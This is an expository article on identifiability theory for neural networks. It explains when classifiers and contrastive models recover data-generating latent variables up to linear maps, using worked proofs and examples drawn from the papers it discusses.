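# When classifier networks recover the true latent variables of their data up to a linear transformation

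## What does it mean for a classifier to recover latent variables?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list. It is trained only to predict these labels well. Yet a linear model fitted to its internal activations, called a linear probe, can often predict properties that played no part in the training, such as an object's position in the picture.

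In identifiability theory, a branch of statistics, researchers look for conditions on the data, the labels and the network that guarantee that every optimal classifier represents the variables that generated its inputs in a form a linear map can read. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem of this kind for ordinary supervised classification in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*. They offer it as a possible explanation for the success of transfer learning, where a linear readout of previously learned features solves a new task.

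### The setting

A computer program draws one object on a plain background. Three numbers determine the picture: the object's horizontal position p, its size s, and the roundness r of its outline. A person then labels the object's shape, for example as "square", "disc" or "rounded square". The three numbers are the latent variables, the unobserved quantities assumed to have generated the input, and together they form the vector z = (p, s, r). The program is the generator g, so the picture is x = g(z). The theory usually requires g to be injective, meaning that different values of z always produce different pictures. If two values produced the same picture, no network could tell from the picture which one had generated it.

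The classifier has two parts. The encoder f is everything up to the layer before the logits, and the vector f(x) that it outputs there is the feature vector. The head W is the final linear layer, with one weight vector w_c for each class c. The inner product w_c·f(x) is the logit of class c, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(c | x) = exp(w_c·f(x)) / Σ_j exp(w_j·f(x))

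Training lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log P(true label | x). A global minimiser is an encoder and head that together reach the lowest possible expected loss on the full data distribution. If the network is flexible enough to express the true class probabilities, a global minimiser outputs them exactly. The central theorems concern such minimisers, so they assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

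In a softmax classifier, the log-odds of class a against class b equal (w_a − w_b)·f(x), because the two probabilities share a denominator that cancels in their ratio. The log-odds are thus linear in the features f(x), however complex the encoder f is. Multiplying every feature vector by an invertible matrix M and every class vector by the inverse transpose of M leaves all the inner products unchanged. The original and transformed classifiers therefore make identical predictions and have the same loss on any dataset. This means a plain classifier can at best recover the latent variables up to a linear map, unless one adds constraints, for instance on the length of the class vectors.

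To compare features with latent variables, we compose the two functions into h(z) = f(g(z)), which maps the true position, size and roundness to the features. The classifier recovers the latent variables up to a linear map when h(z) = Az for some invertible matrix A. Checking this directly requires knowing g and z, which the owner of the drawing program does but the owner of a collection of photographs does not.

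If squares and discs turn up equally often at every position, a perfect classifier can discard the position p. Any theorem that guarantees the recovery of position must therefore assume that the class probabilities depend on it. So suppose that discs appear mostly on the right and that squares are mostly large.

### How much may differ

In classical statistics, a model is identifiable when two parameter settings that give the same distribution must be the same setting. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives the example of swapping two neurons in a hidden layer together with all their connections, which changes the weights but not the function. The remedy is to compare functions instead of weights and allow them to differ by certain kinds of map. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear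 ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) defines a model as identifiable up to an equivalence relation when equal data distributions imply equivalent parameters. The value of an identifiability theorem then depends on which maps it permits. The usual candidates follow, from strong to weak.

| Permitted map | An example of h(p, s) | What one can still read off |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and scaling | (−2s, 5p) | Each feature is one latent variable, in unknown order, unit and sign |
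| Orthogonal | (0.8p + 0.6s, −0.6p + 0.8s) | Distances and angles between latent vectors |
| Linear | (p + 3s, 2s) | Each latent variable, as a weighted sum of features |
| Affine | (p + 3s + 7, 2s − 1) | The same, after subtracting a constant |
| Arbitrary invertible | (p·eˢ, eˢ) | All the information, in no particular form |

Permutation and scaling is close to what the literature calls disentanglement, where a change in one latent variable changes one feature. Nobody should expect more than this. As Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, ask, should an object's horizontal coordinate run from left to right or from right to left? The data cannot settle that. (The ladder is slightly crooked, by the way. Multiplying a coordinate by 5 is not an orthogonal map. Nelson and colleagues keep the steps nested by allowing only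 permutations and changes of sign at the top.)

With a linear map, position can still be computed exactly from the features. In the table's example, it is the first feature minus one and a half times the second, and fitting a probe will recover those weights. But no single feature measures position, so anyone interpreting the features one at a time will not find it. An affine map makes little further difference, since a probe with an intercept absorbs the added constant.

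Guaranteeing recovery of z only up to an arbitrary invertible map would be trivial. The generator g is injective, so the picture is already an invertible function of z, and an "encoder" that output the raw pixels would qualify. The linear theorems guarantee that the encoder has undone the generator's nonlinear distortion.

### Agreement and recovery

The phrase "identifiable up to a linear map" covers two claims that are easily confused. The first is agreement between models, which means that the features of two separately trained networks are linear functions of each other, f′(x) = A f(x). The second is recovery of the true latent variables, which means that the features are a linear function of z. Roeder and colleagues prove agreement under a condition on the class vectors. Reizinger and colleagues prove recovery under assumptions about how the data arose, and they note that the earlier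 result relates learned features only to other learned features.

In March 2026, Nelson and colleagues called agreement "statistical identifiability" and recovery "structural identifiability", and defined both with a tolerance ε. Statistical identifiability requires that for any two minimisers, some permitted map brings the features of one to within ε of the features of the other. Structural identifiability requires that for every minimiser, some permitted map brings its features to within ε of the true latent variables. The statistical notion is the textbook one. The structural notion comes from econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether observed data could have come from only one underlying structure.

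If two classifiers both recover the latent variables, their features agree up to a linear transformation. If f(x) = Az and f′(x) = A′z, with both matrices invertible, then f′(x) = A′A⁻¹f(x). But classifiers can also agree without recovering the latent variables. Suppose only the position p varies, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and there are two labels, "disc" and "square", where the true log-odds of "disc" against "square" are p³. A classifier with a single feature gets the probabilities right only if (w_disc − w_square)·f(x) = p³, so f(x) must be a constant times p³. If a hundred such classifiers were trained perfectly from different random seeds, their features would all be multiples of one another, but none would be a linear function of position.

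If the log-odds were p² instead, the hundred classifiers would agree just as well, but their features would no longer even distinguish left from right. Someone who compared the models only with each other would see perfect agreement in both cases. Nelson and colleagues make the same point with ordinary regression. If you fit a straight line to data from a curve, then with enough data every fit gives the same line, even though the true relationship isn't linear.

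### Why pictures alone are not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the classical method for trying to recover z from the pictures without labels. It assumes that the latent variables are statistically independent and searches for a transformation of the data whose outputs are independent. When the generator is linear and at most one latent variable is Gaussian, ICA recovers z up to permutation and scaling, but it fails when the generator is nonlinear.

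The simplest failure occurs when the latent variables, say position p and size s, are independent standard Gaussians. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(p² + s²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees therefore gives new variables, (p + s)/√2 and (p − s)/√2, that are also independent standard Gaussians. A second generator could take these new variables, undo the rotation, and then draw the picture as before. It would produce exactly the same pictures with the same frequencies, so the data cannot determine whether "position" or "position plus size" is the real variable. Khemakhem and colleagues give this argument for any number of dimensions and any orthogonal matrix.

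Rotations are linear, so they don't prevent recovery up to a linear map, but the same symmetry also allows nonlinear maps that do. For example, we can rotate each point about the origin by an angle equal to its distance from the origin. Each ring of points maps onto itself, so the Gaussian distribution stays the same, but the new variables are a nonlinear function of the old ones. A generator that first undoes this twist also fits the data perfectly.

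Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the same problem arises for any two or more independent latent variables that have a density, not only Gaussian ones.

1. Push each variable through its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Push the result through the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, which makes it standard Gaussian.
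3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

The resulting variables have exactly the same distribution as the originals, but each one depends on all of the originals. Infinitely many matrices have this effect, so infinitely many different sets of latent variables could explain the same pictures.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already shown in 1999 that assuming the latent variables are independent does little to identify them. By their theorem, as Khemakhem and colleagues restate it, any random vector can be transformed into independent standard Gaussian components, the first of which is just a stretched version of whichever variable one chose to put first. Applied to the pixels of a picture, this means that any pixel qualifies as one of the picture's independent sources, which is absurd. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with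 Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) states that infinitely many solutions exist, with no trivial relation between them.

These results concern arbitrary generators. Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure which a well-chosen method could exploit, but their experiments offer little evidence that the methods they tested do so. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six unsupervised methods and seven data sets, and scored how well each model had separated the latent variables. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

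A class label shows which pictures belong together. The discs sit to the right of centre in latent space, and the twist would smear their cloud into something like a comma, so it can be ruled out if we assume that each class forms a round Gaussian cloud. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) states the general requirement that the distribution of z must vary sufficiently with the label or some other observed variable. The round-cloud assumption still cannot rule out a plain rotation, which keeps round clouds round. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that when the classes are Gaussians that differ only in location, the remaining linear map cannot be reduced to a permutation.

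### Three measures

The most common measure of how close h is to linear is the R² of a linear fit. Experimenters regress a latent variable on the features, usually with an intercept, and compute one minus the ratio of the mean squared prediction error to the variance of that variable. A value of 1 means that the fit is exact, and 0 means that it does no better than guessing the mean. An invertible linear map of the features leaves R² unchanged, so R² is the natural measure of recovery up to a linear or affine map.

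A linear regression can fit well even when h is not linear. In the example with the cubic log-odds, the best linear prediction of p from p³ has an R² of 0.84, even though h is a cubic. The direction of the regression also matters. If an encoder has two features, p and p³, a linear probe can predict position p from them perfectly, yet h is not linear. Regressing the features on p instead reveals this, because no linear function of p fits p³ exactly.

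The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is stricter than R². Khemakhem and colleagues describe computing the absolute correlation between every latent variable and every feature, matching them one to one so that the matched correlations are as high as possible, and averaging over the matches. MCC measures recovery up to permutation and scaling, so linearly mixing the latent variables can lower MCC without lowering R². If position p and size s are independent with equal variance and the features are p + s and p − s, R² is 1 but MCC is only about 0.71.

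Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats its two sets of variables symmetrically. It finds a weighted sum of the first set and a weighted sum of the second that correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats this for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If two feature sets have equal dimension and no redundant features, and their canonical correlations all equal 1, each set is an affine function of the other. The weakness of CCA is that it ignores scale, so a direction in which the features barely vary counts as much as one that accounts for most of their variation.

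All three measures can compare a model's features with the true latent variables or with another model's features. *I Don't Need u* (2021), a study of whether reruns of the same unsupervised model agree, computes MCC directly between runs to test agreement up to permutation, and computes it after aligning the runs by CCA to test agreement up to an affine map. A score near 1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the features were compared with. For photographs, the comparison is usually with another model or with annotations used in place of z, because the true latent variables are not recorded.

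## Why do classifiers with the same predictions have linearly related features?

Train the shape classifier twice from different random seeds, and the two networks will end up with different weights. Suppose they nevertheless output the same probabilities for every picture. Then, under a condition on their class vectors, a single matrix turns the features of the first network into the features of the second, however many nonlinear layers produced them. Roeder and colleagues proved this in 2020 for all models of the form

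P(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y))

Their g(y) is the vector of class y and is unrelated to the generator g, so we still call it w_y.

The simplest member of this family is an ordinary classifier, whose softmax sum runs over a fixed list of K classes. In other members, the label is a word or part of an image, a second network computes w_y from that label, and the candidates in the sum change from one input to the next.

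### The theorem and its proof

Adding the same vector v to every class vector changes every logit by f(x)·v, which the softmax cancels, so only the differences between class vectors affect the predictions. For models with M features, the diversity condition requires M pairs of classes (a, b) whose differences w_a − w_b are linearly independent. These differences form the columns of an M × M matrix L, and the differences for the same pairs in the second model form the columns of L′. The condition holds if both matrices are invertible. Since K class vectors have at most K − 1 linearly independent differences, a classifier needs at least M + 1 classes to meet the condition.

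The theorem is that if the diversity condition holds and P(y | x) = P′(y | x) for every input x and label y, then there is an invertible matrix A such that f′(x) = A f(x) for every x.

1. Take one of the pairs, (a, b). The two models give equal probabilities, so they also give equal likelihood ratios: P′(a | x) / P′(b | x) = P(a | x) / P(b | x).
2. Take logarithms. The softmax denominators cancel, as in any log-odds, which leaves (w′_a − w′_b)·f′(x) = (w_a − w_b)·f(x).
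3. Write down this equation for all M pairs. Together they say L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x).
4. Multiply both sides by the inverse of L′ᵀ. The result is f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x), so A = (L L′⁻¹)ᵀ. Because L is invertible as well, so is A.

L and L′ do not depend on the input x, so A is the same for every picture, which makes the relation linear. If the head has biases, each equation in step 3 gains a constant, and the two feature vectors are related by an affine map instead. Roeder and colleagues derive the correct formula for A but mistakenly drop the transpose when they name A in the next line, so computing with their definition gives the wrong features.

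The vector Lᵀ f(x) in step 3 is a list of M of the model's log-odds. Under the diversity condition, the features are this list multiplied by a fixed matrix, so they contain no information beyond the predictions. Two models with the same predictions have the same list, so their features can differ only because of the matrix. If a linear probe can recover an object's position from the features, another linear probe could therefore recover it from the logarithms of the predicted probabilities.

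### Three classes and two features

Let the first model have the class vectors (0, 0) for squares, (1, 0) for discs and (0, 1) for rounded squares. Let the second have (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). Comparing discs with squares gives 2f′₁ = f₁, and comparing rounded squares with squares gives f′₁ + f′₂ = f₂. There is only one solution:

f′ = (f₁/2, f₂ − f₁/2)

If the first model's features for a picture are (1, 2), its logits are 0, 1 and 2, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. To make the same prediction, the second model must have the features (0.5, 1.5), which give the logits 0, 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The formula without the transpose would give the features (−0.5, 2) and the logits 0, −1 and 1.5, which lead to a different prediction.

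Without the rounded squares in the list of labels, the only remaining equation is 2f′₁ = f₁, and the second feature no longer enters any logit. At f = (1, 2) the probability of "disc" is 0.73, and it would be the same if the second feature were 200. Three networks could therefore make identical predictions even if the second feature was the object's position in one, the cube of the position in another, and the number of dark pixels in the third. The direction that the predictions leave undetermined can also be a combination of features. If the two class vectors were (0, 0) and (1, 1), the predictions would determine the sum of the features but not their difference.

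Having M + 1 classes is necessary but not sufficient. For example, the class vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) give three classes for two features, but they all lie on one line, so the predictions still don't constrain the second feature. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the theorem that covers such cases and pairs of models with different numbers of features. In these cases, equal predictions determine only the part of the features that contributes to differences between logits, and only up to an invertible linear map. The dimension of this part, which they call the model's effective complexity, is the same for every model with the same predictions. The rest can differ arbitrarily between these models, so a probe that relies on it may work in one model and fail in another.

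### How much the diversity condition demands

Roeder and colleagues regard the condition as mild once there are enough classes, because random initialisation and random training updates have zero probability of producing M + 1 class vectors whose differences are exactly dependent. But the differences can still be almost dependent. If the class vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), the log-odds of the third class against the second are only 0.01·f₂, so a discrepancy of 0.05 between two models' log-odds corresponds to a discrepancy of 5 in that feature. In the 2021 ICML version of their paper, they suggest choosing other pairs until the matrix is well behaved. That can work when the classes are words or image patches and there are thousands to choose from. It helps little when a classifier has only a few class vectors and they all lie close to one line or plane, since every choice of pairs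 has the same defect.

The 2021 version is also more cautious about ordinary classifiers. It concedes that the required number of classes "may be restrictive" and calls the theorem's application to supervised learning "an interesting curiosity". The main interest was in pretraining, where labels are plentiful. (Many real classifiers have more features than classes, which rules out the condition from the start.)

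*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that only one of the two models needs to satisfy diversity, as long as that model's features, and not only its class-vector differences, span all M dimensions. The second model's matrix L′ is then automatically invertible, because step 3 makes the first model's features equal to (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ f′(x), and these could not span M dimensions if L′ had a lower rank.

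The argument fails without the requirement on the features. Suppose the first model's features always have the form (t, 0), and its class vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second model has features (t, t³) and class vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0). Both models produce the logits 0, t and 0. The first model's class vectors are diverse, since their differences span the plane, but no matrix turns (t, 0) into (t, t³).

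Nielsen and colleagues state that, if one model meets the diversity condition, two models make the same predictions exactly when their features and class-vector differences match up to an invertible linear map. The encoders can differ in architecture and number of layers, as long as the models have the same labels and the same number of features.

This statement also corrects a detail of the original theorem, which relates the class vectors themselves by a matrix, w′_y = B w_y. If we shift the second model's class vectors in the example above to (5, 5), (7, 5) and (6, 6), its predictions stay the same, but no matrix sends (0, 0) to (5, 5). A linear map exists only after we subtract a reference class's vector from all the others in each model. The original proof starts from vectors with a constant 1 attached, which would allow for such a shift, but Roeder and colleagues lose the shift when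 they delete the row and column for the constant. This omission doesn't affect the conclusion about the features f.

### Do trained networks agree?

Finite training never makes two networks' predictions exactly equal, so Roeder and colleagues tested how close to linear the relation between real networks' features is. In the simplest experiment, they drew points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and divided the plane into 18 classes by angle around the origin. They fitted a reference network to these classes and relabelled the points with its predictions, which guaranteed that another network of the same architecture could express the labelling. They also added 20 input dimensions of pure noise to make the task harder. They then trained two networks, each with two features, from different random initialisations. The mean canonical correlation between the networks' features rose during training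 and reached its maximum after about 4,000 iterations, when the relation was close to linear. The experiment used far more classes than two features require, and its result rests on a single pair of networks.

The second experiment trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using contrastive predictive coding, which makes its own labels instead of using the classes. Given a patch from the top half of a photograph, the network has to pick out the patch from the bottom half of the same photograph among patches from other photographs in the batch. A batch of 256 photographs offers enough candidates to support the 64-dimensional feature vectors, whereas ten classes could have supported at most nine dimensions.

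Similarity between separately trained networks rose over the course of training. It also rose with the amount of data, and with the width of the hidden layers as this went from 64 to 8,192 units. Roeder and colleagues averaged the comparisons for data and width over five pairs of networks. In their view these experiments "validate" the theorem, although a proof needs no validation. What the trends do suggest is that larger networks with more data come nearer to the situation that the theorem assumes, and in 2021 Roeder and colleagues themselves named underfitting as a reason for weak agreement. Neither experiment includes a comparison network that violates the diversity condition, so one cannot tell how much of the agreement would have arisen anyway. (A further test, on the language model GPT-2, compared the last layer with earlier ones.)

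Later work supports the effect of width but shows that agreement can fail. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, trained networks on a similar task with 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes. They used 20 random seeds and widths from 16 to 256, and kept only networks with accuracy above 90%. Wider networks had more similar predictions and features, and these similarities varied less from one pair of networks to the next.

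The same researchers also trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with its ordinary ten labels. They gave it only two features, so ten classes were more than enough. Two of the networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their features was only 0.55. In each network the pictures of a class form a cluster, but some of the clusters were arranged differently. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one network, and between the automobiles and the horses in the other.

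This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes equal predictions, not equal losses. Two classifiers can be wrong equally often on different pictures, or spread their remaining probability over different classes. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical, was about 1.1 in either direction, nearly as large as the loss. Nielsen and colleagues also prove that even a tiny divergence would not guarantee similar features. Applying the theorem to two trained networks therefore requires comparing their probabilities on each picture, not just their accuracy.

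### Why the true latent variables never appear

The proof uses only the class vectors and the predicted probabilities, so it needs no assumptions about the generator g, the distribution of z, or how the labels arose. For the composed map h, the theorem gives only h′(z) = A h(z), so any nonlinear distortion in h also appears in h′, as it did with the cubic log-odds.

In a 2025 simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, each class consists of a slice of the plane and the slice opposite it, so the points x and −x always have the same label. A network can therefore classify perfectly while giving x and −x the same features. Agreement scores were higher between the wider networks, but the task did not require any of them to preserve a point's position, and the scores would not have shown whether it was lost.

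The theorem extends to the true latent variables z if we also assume that the true class probabilities are a softmax of linear functions of z. The process that produced the data then belongs to the model family, with z as its feature vector. A classifier that predicts perfectly has the same class probabilities as this process, so the same four steps give f(x) = Az, provided that the diversity condition holds for both. In the 18-class simulation, the reference network serves as this process. For photographs, the assumption could be false, and even perfect agreement between networks is not evidence for it.

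### Modelling the picture instead of the label

Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, proved a closely related result at about the same time. Theirs is a conditional energy-based model, which assigns an energy to each combination of picture and label and treats pictures with low energy as probable. It uses the same inner product as a classifier, but it predicts the picture from the label:

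p(x | y) = exp(−f(x)·w_y) / Z(y)

Here Z(y) is an integral over all possible pictures. It depends on the label, so it doesn't cancel when one compares two labels as in step 2. But it doesn't depend on the picture, so it only adds a constant. The rest of the argument still holds, and the features of two models with the same distribution are related by an affine map, f′(x) = A f(x) + c. The diversity condition is nearly the same and requires M + 1 values of y whose vectors have M independent differences. The encoder must also be differentiable with a Jacobian of full rank, which makes sense only for continuous inputs. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues doesn't require this, so it also covers text.

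The energy-based model is harder to train because its likelihood contains an integral over all possible images, which nobody can compute. But Khemakhem and colleagues prove a stronger theorem for it. If the features are non-negative, or if the model also uses their squares, the features are determined up to permutation, scaling and a shift.

Their experiments also include a comparison with a model trained without labels, which the CIFAR-10 experiment lacks. They trained the model with labels and an energy-based model without them, each from 20 random initialisations on each of three image collections (the handwritten digits of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the hundred classes of CIFAR-100). The features of the model with labels were more consistent across runs, both before and after linear alignment.

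Khemakhem and colleagues also tested whether features learned from eight classes help to tell apart two new ones. On pictures of clothing, a simple classifier reached 77.1% accuracy with these features, against 56.3% with features from the model trained without labels. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 64.4% and 51.9%. They credit identifiability for the gain, but only one of the two models was trained with labels, which may well improve features for other reasons.

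None of this involves true latent variables either. Khemakhem and colleagues add a separate model of how the data arose, in which the label changes the distribution of the latent variables z in a prescribed way and an invertible function turns z into the picture. They need this model to prove that the features recover the components of z, up to their order and a transformation of each component.

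## How did earlier methods recover latent variables by solving a classification task?

The twist described in the first section leaves a round Gaussian cloud unchanged, so we cannot rule it out from unlabelled pictures. Suppose the drawing program now produces a film. In the first minute, position p and size s, both measured from their averages, have variance 1. In the second minute, the variance of p rises to 4, which stretches the cloud into an ellipse. The twist would bend this ellipse into a spiral, so we can reject the twist if we assume that the latent variables are independent Gaussians in each minute.

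A label can therefore supply the missing information by changing the distribution of the latent variables, even if it describes nothing in the picture. But some changes don't help. If the variance of s had also risen to 4, the cloud would have stayed round in both minutes, and the labels would not have ruled out the twist.

### Naming the time segment

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, built a training method on this idea:

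1. Cut a time series into segments, for example of equal length.
2. Label every data point with the number of its segment.
3. Train an ordinary softmax classifier to predict this number from the data point alone.
4. Throw away the head and keep the last hidden layer as the features.

Their theorem assumes that a smooth, invertible generator produced the data from n independent latent variables, and that the network has n features. In segment t, each latent variable has the log-density

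log p_t(z_i) = λ_i(t)·q(z_i) − log Z_i(t)

This is an exponential family of order one. The sufficient statistic q is the same in every segment, and only its coefficient λ_i(t) changes. Z_i(t) makes the probabilities add up to one. For a Gaussian with mean 0, q(z) is −z²/2 and the coefficient is one divided by the variance.

The theorem also requires a diversity condition. Let L be the matrix whose row for each segment t has entries λ_i(t) − λ_i(1). L must have rank n, which requires at least n + 1 segments. In the film where both variances rise together, the two columns of L are equal, so the condition fails.

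The conclusion is that q(z) = A f(x) + d for some invertible matrix A and constant vector d, where q(z) is the list of the n values q(z_i). The proof resembles the one for two classifiers with the same predictions, with the true process in place of the second classifier:

1. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier's log-odds equal the true ones. For segments of equal length, (w_t − w_1)·f(x) + b_t − b_1 = log p_t(x) − log p_1(x), where the b's are the biases of the head.
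2. The log-density of the data point x is the log-density of z plus a term for how much the generator stretches or squeezes space at that point. The generator is the same in every segment, so this term cancels.
3. What remains on the right is Σ_i (λ_i(t) − λ_i(1))·q(z_i) plus a constant.
4. Collect the equations for all segments. Since L has full rank, they can be solved for q(z).

The second step explains why nobody needs to know the generator. However complicated the generator is, it doesn't affect the ratio between two densities at the same point.

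But the theorem guarantees only q(z), which may differ from z. Suppose the only latent variable is the object's position z, with mean 0 throughout and variance 1 in one segment and 4 in the other. If the segments are equally long, the log-odds of the first against the second are ln 2 − 3z²/8. A classifier with one feature can match these log-odds only if the feature is a multiple of z² plus a constant. Objects two units left and two units right of centre both have log-odds of −0.81, so they have the same feature value. A linear probe for position would have an R² of 0, because z and z² are uncorrelated when the distribution is symmetric. As with the p² log-odds in the first section, optimal classifiers would still agree with one another.

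The learned feature depends on how the segments differ. If the mean moves from 0 to 1 and the variance stays at 1, the log-odds of the second segment against the first are z − ½, so the feature is linear in z. Hyvärinen and Morioka handle such cases with a baseline term in the log-density, which is the same in every segment and cancels in the log-odds. If both the mean and the variance change, the log-odds contain both z and z². Recovering z and z² separately takes two features for each latent variable and correspondingly more segments.

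The sign can in principle be recovered afterwards. The pictures with the object exactly in the centre divide the rest into those with the object on the left and those with it on the right. Flipping the sign of the statistic in one group gives a quantity that rises steadily with position. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove this for any q that depends only on the size of z and changes steadily with it, but they warn that the procedure may be very difficult to carry out. The unknown matrix A is easier to deal with, since ordinary linear ICA can separate the statistics.

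They tested the method on 20 artificial latent variables whose spread changed between segments. The variables had Laplace distributions, for which the sufficient statistic is −|z|, so they scored the method by correlating its features, after linear ICA, with the absolute values of the latent variables. This score cannot show that the method loses the variables' signs. The method recovered the absolute values reasonably well, and did better with more segments and worse with more layers in the generator. A denoising autoencoder and an older kernel method failed whenever the generator was nonlinear.

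A further test used recordings of magnetic fields from the brains of nine resting volunteers. A classifier trained to distinguish 12.5-second segments of the recordings provided ten features. A linear model used these features to predict whether a volunteer was hearing, seeing or feeling a stimulus, or resting, and it was more accurate with them than with features from the other methods. This is evidence that the features were useful, but nobody knows the true latent variables of a brain recording, so the experiment could not test whether the classifier had recovered them.

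### Telling true pairs from shuffled ones

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) replaced the segment number with any observed quantity u that affects the latent variables, such as the previous frame of a film, the sound that accompanies an image, or a class label. The latent variables must be independent of one another once u is known.

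The network now receives a data point and a value of u, and classifies them as a "true pair" or a "shuffled pair" instead of predicting u. The value is the point's own in a true pair and comes from another point chosen at random in a shuffled pair. At the optimum, the log-odds of "true pair" are log p(x | u) − log p(x), and the generator's stretching term again cancels.

Hyvärinen and colleagues build these log-odds as a sum Σ_i ψ_i(f_i(x), u), in which each feature f_i(x) passes through its own flexible function ψ_i. A softmax head instead computes each logit as one weighted sum of all the features. Using a separate function for each feature rules out interactions between features. If a feature mixed two latent variables, the sum would in general contain interactions between those variables that the true log-odds do not have.

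To exclude the remaining exceptions, the theorem includes an "assumption of variability". For each value of u, the first and second derivatives of log p(z_i | u) with respect to z_i, computed for all n latent variables, form a list of 2n numbers. At every point z, there must be 2n + 1 values of u for which subtracting one of the lists from the other 2n gives linearly independent vectors. If the network's features are also an invertible function of the data, each feature is an invertible function of a single latent variable. A feature therefore cannot be the square of a latent variable or a linear mixture of several, but it can still be the cube of one, and the order of the variables remains unknown.

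This assumption fails for a Gaussian whose mean is always 0 and whose variance alone changes. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the two derivatives are (μ − z)/σ² and −1/σ². When μ = 0, the first is always z times the second, so the lists can have at most n independent differences instead of 2n. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that every exponential family of order one fails in the same way. For these families they prove a separate theorem, which guarantees only the sufficient statistics, up to a linear map. The ambiguity in time-contrastive learning therefore comes from such data rather than from a defect in the algorithm.

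They also say that Gaussians whose mean and variance both change are too simple. This seems to be a slip, since changing μ alters the first derivative but not the second, so the two derivatives can vary independently, as the assumption requires.

The variable u must not be a function of the data point x, a restriction that bears directly on classifiers. Suppose an observed value is x₁ = z₁ + z₂, and u is set to x₁. Given u, z₁ equals u − z₂, so the two latent variables are no longer independent. Hyvärinen and colleagues conclude that u must provide information that x lacks. Yet they list class labels among the possible choices for u, and a label that the picture fully determines would be a function of x.

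### Finding the matching picture

The variable u can also be another picture. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) gives the example of a second view of the same object with random perturbations. Engineers train many image models in a similar way, without labels, using a loss called InfoNCE. The network receives a picture x, a related picture x̃ (often a cropped or recoloured version of the same photograph) and many unrelated pictures, and has to pick out x̃. The right answer serves as the label. Each candidate's logit is the inner product of its feature vector with f(x), divided by a constant τ called the temperature. The image-patch task in the previous section was of this type.

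Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that this training can recover the true latent variables. They assume that the latent vectors z lie on the surface of a sphere and are spread evenly over it. Given z, the latent vector z̃ of the related picture has a von Mises-Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere, centred on z:

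p(z̃ | z) ∝ exp(κ z·z̃)

The concentration κ determines how close related pictures are. The feature vectors must also have constant length. The proof has three steps.

1. As the number of unrelated pictures grows, the loss approaches (apart from constants) a cross-entropy between the true distribution p(z̃ | z) and a distribution proportional to exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ), where h is again the composition of encoder and generator.
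2. The cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. If the length of the features suits κ and τ, this means that h(z)·h(z̃) = τκ z·z̃ for all z and z̃.
3. A map that preserves all inner products up to a factor is linear. To see this, let e₁, …, e_n be the unit vectors along the axes. Their images h(e_i) are at right angles to one another and all have length √(τκ). The inner product of h(z) with h(e_i) is τκ z_i, so h(z) must be the sum of the vectors z_i h(e_i).

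The features thus equal the latent vector up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale, which preserves the angles between latent vectors. This result relies on the latent vectors being evenly spread, but not on the latent variables being independent. Even spread matters because an optimal classifier estimates the ratio of p(z̃ | z) to the overall density p(z̃). If some regions of latent space are more common than others, p(z̃) is not constant and enters the log-odds.

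Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well encoders recover latent variables when the assumptions are false. They trained encoders on ten artificial latent variables that had passed through a random network. When all assumptions held, a linear fit between features and latent variables had an R² of 99.4%. In eleven settings that violated at least one assumption, for instance with latent variables that filled a box or followed a Gaussian distribution, R² never fell below 98%. The raw observations already scored between 62% and 68%, so the task was not very hard. However, R² dropped sharply once the latent vectors as a whole were more concentrated than related pictures were around each other, because unrelated pictures then resemble the original as closely as the related one does.

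Zimmermann and colleagues also prove a version for latent variables in a box or another convex region that uses distances instead of inner products. It guarantees recovery up to an affine map. For some distances, such as the sum of absolute differences along the axes, this map can only reorder, flip and rescale the variables, because a general rotation would change the distances.

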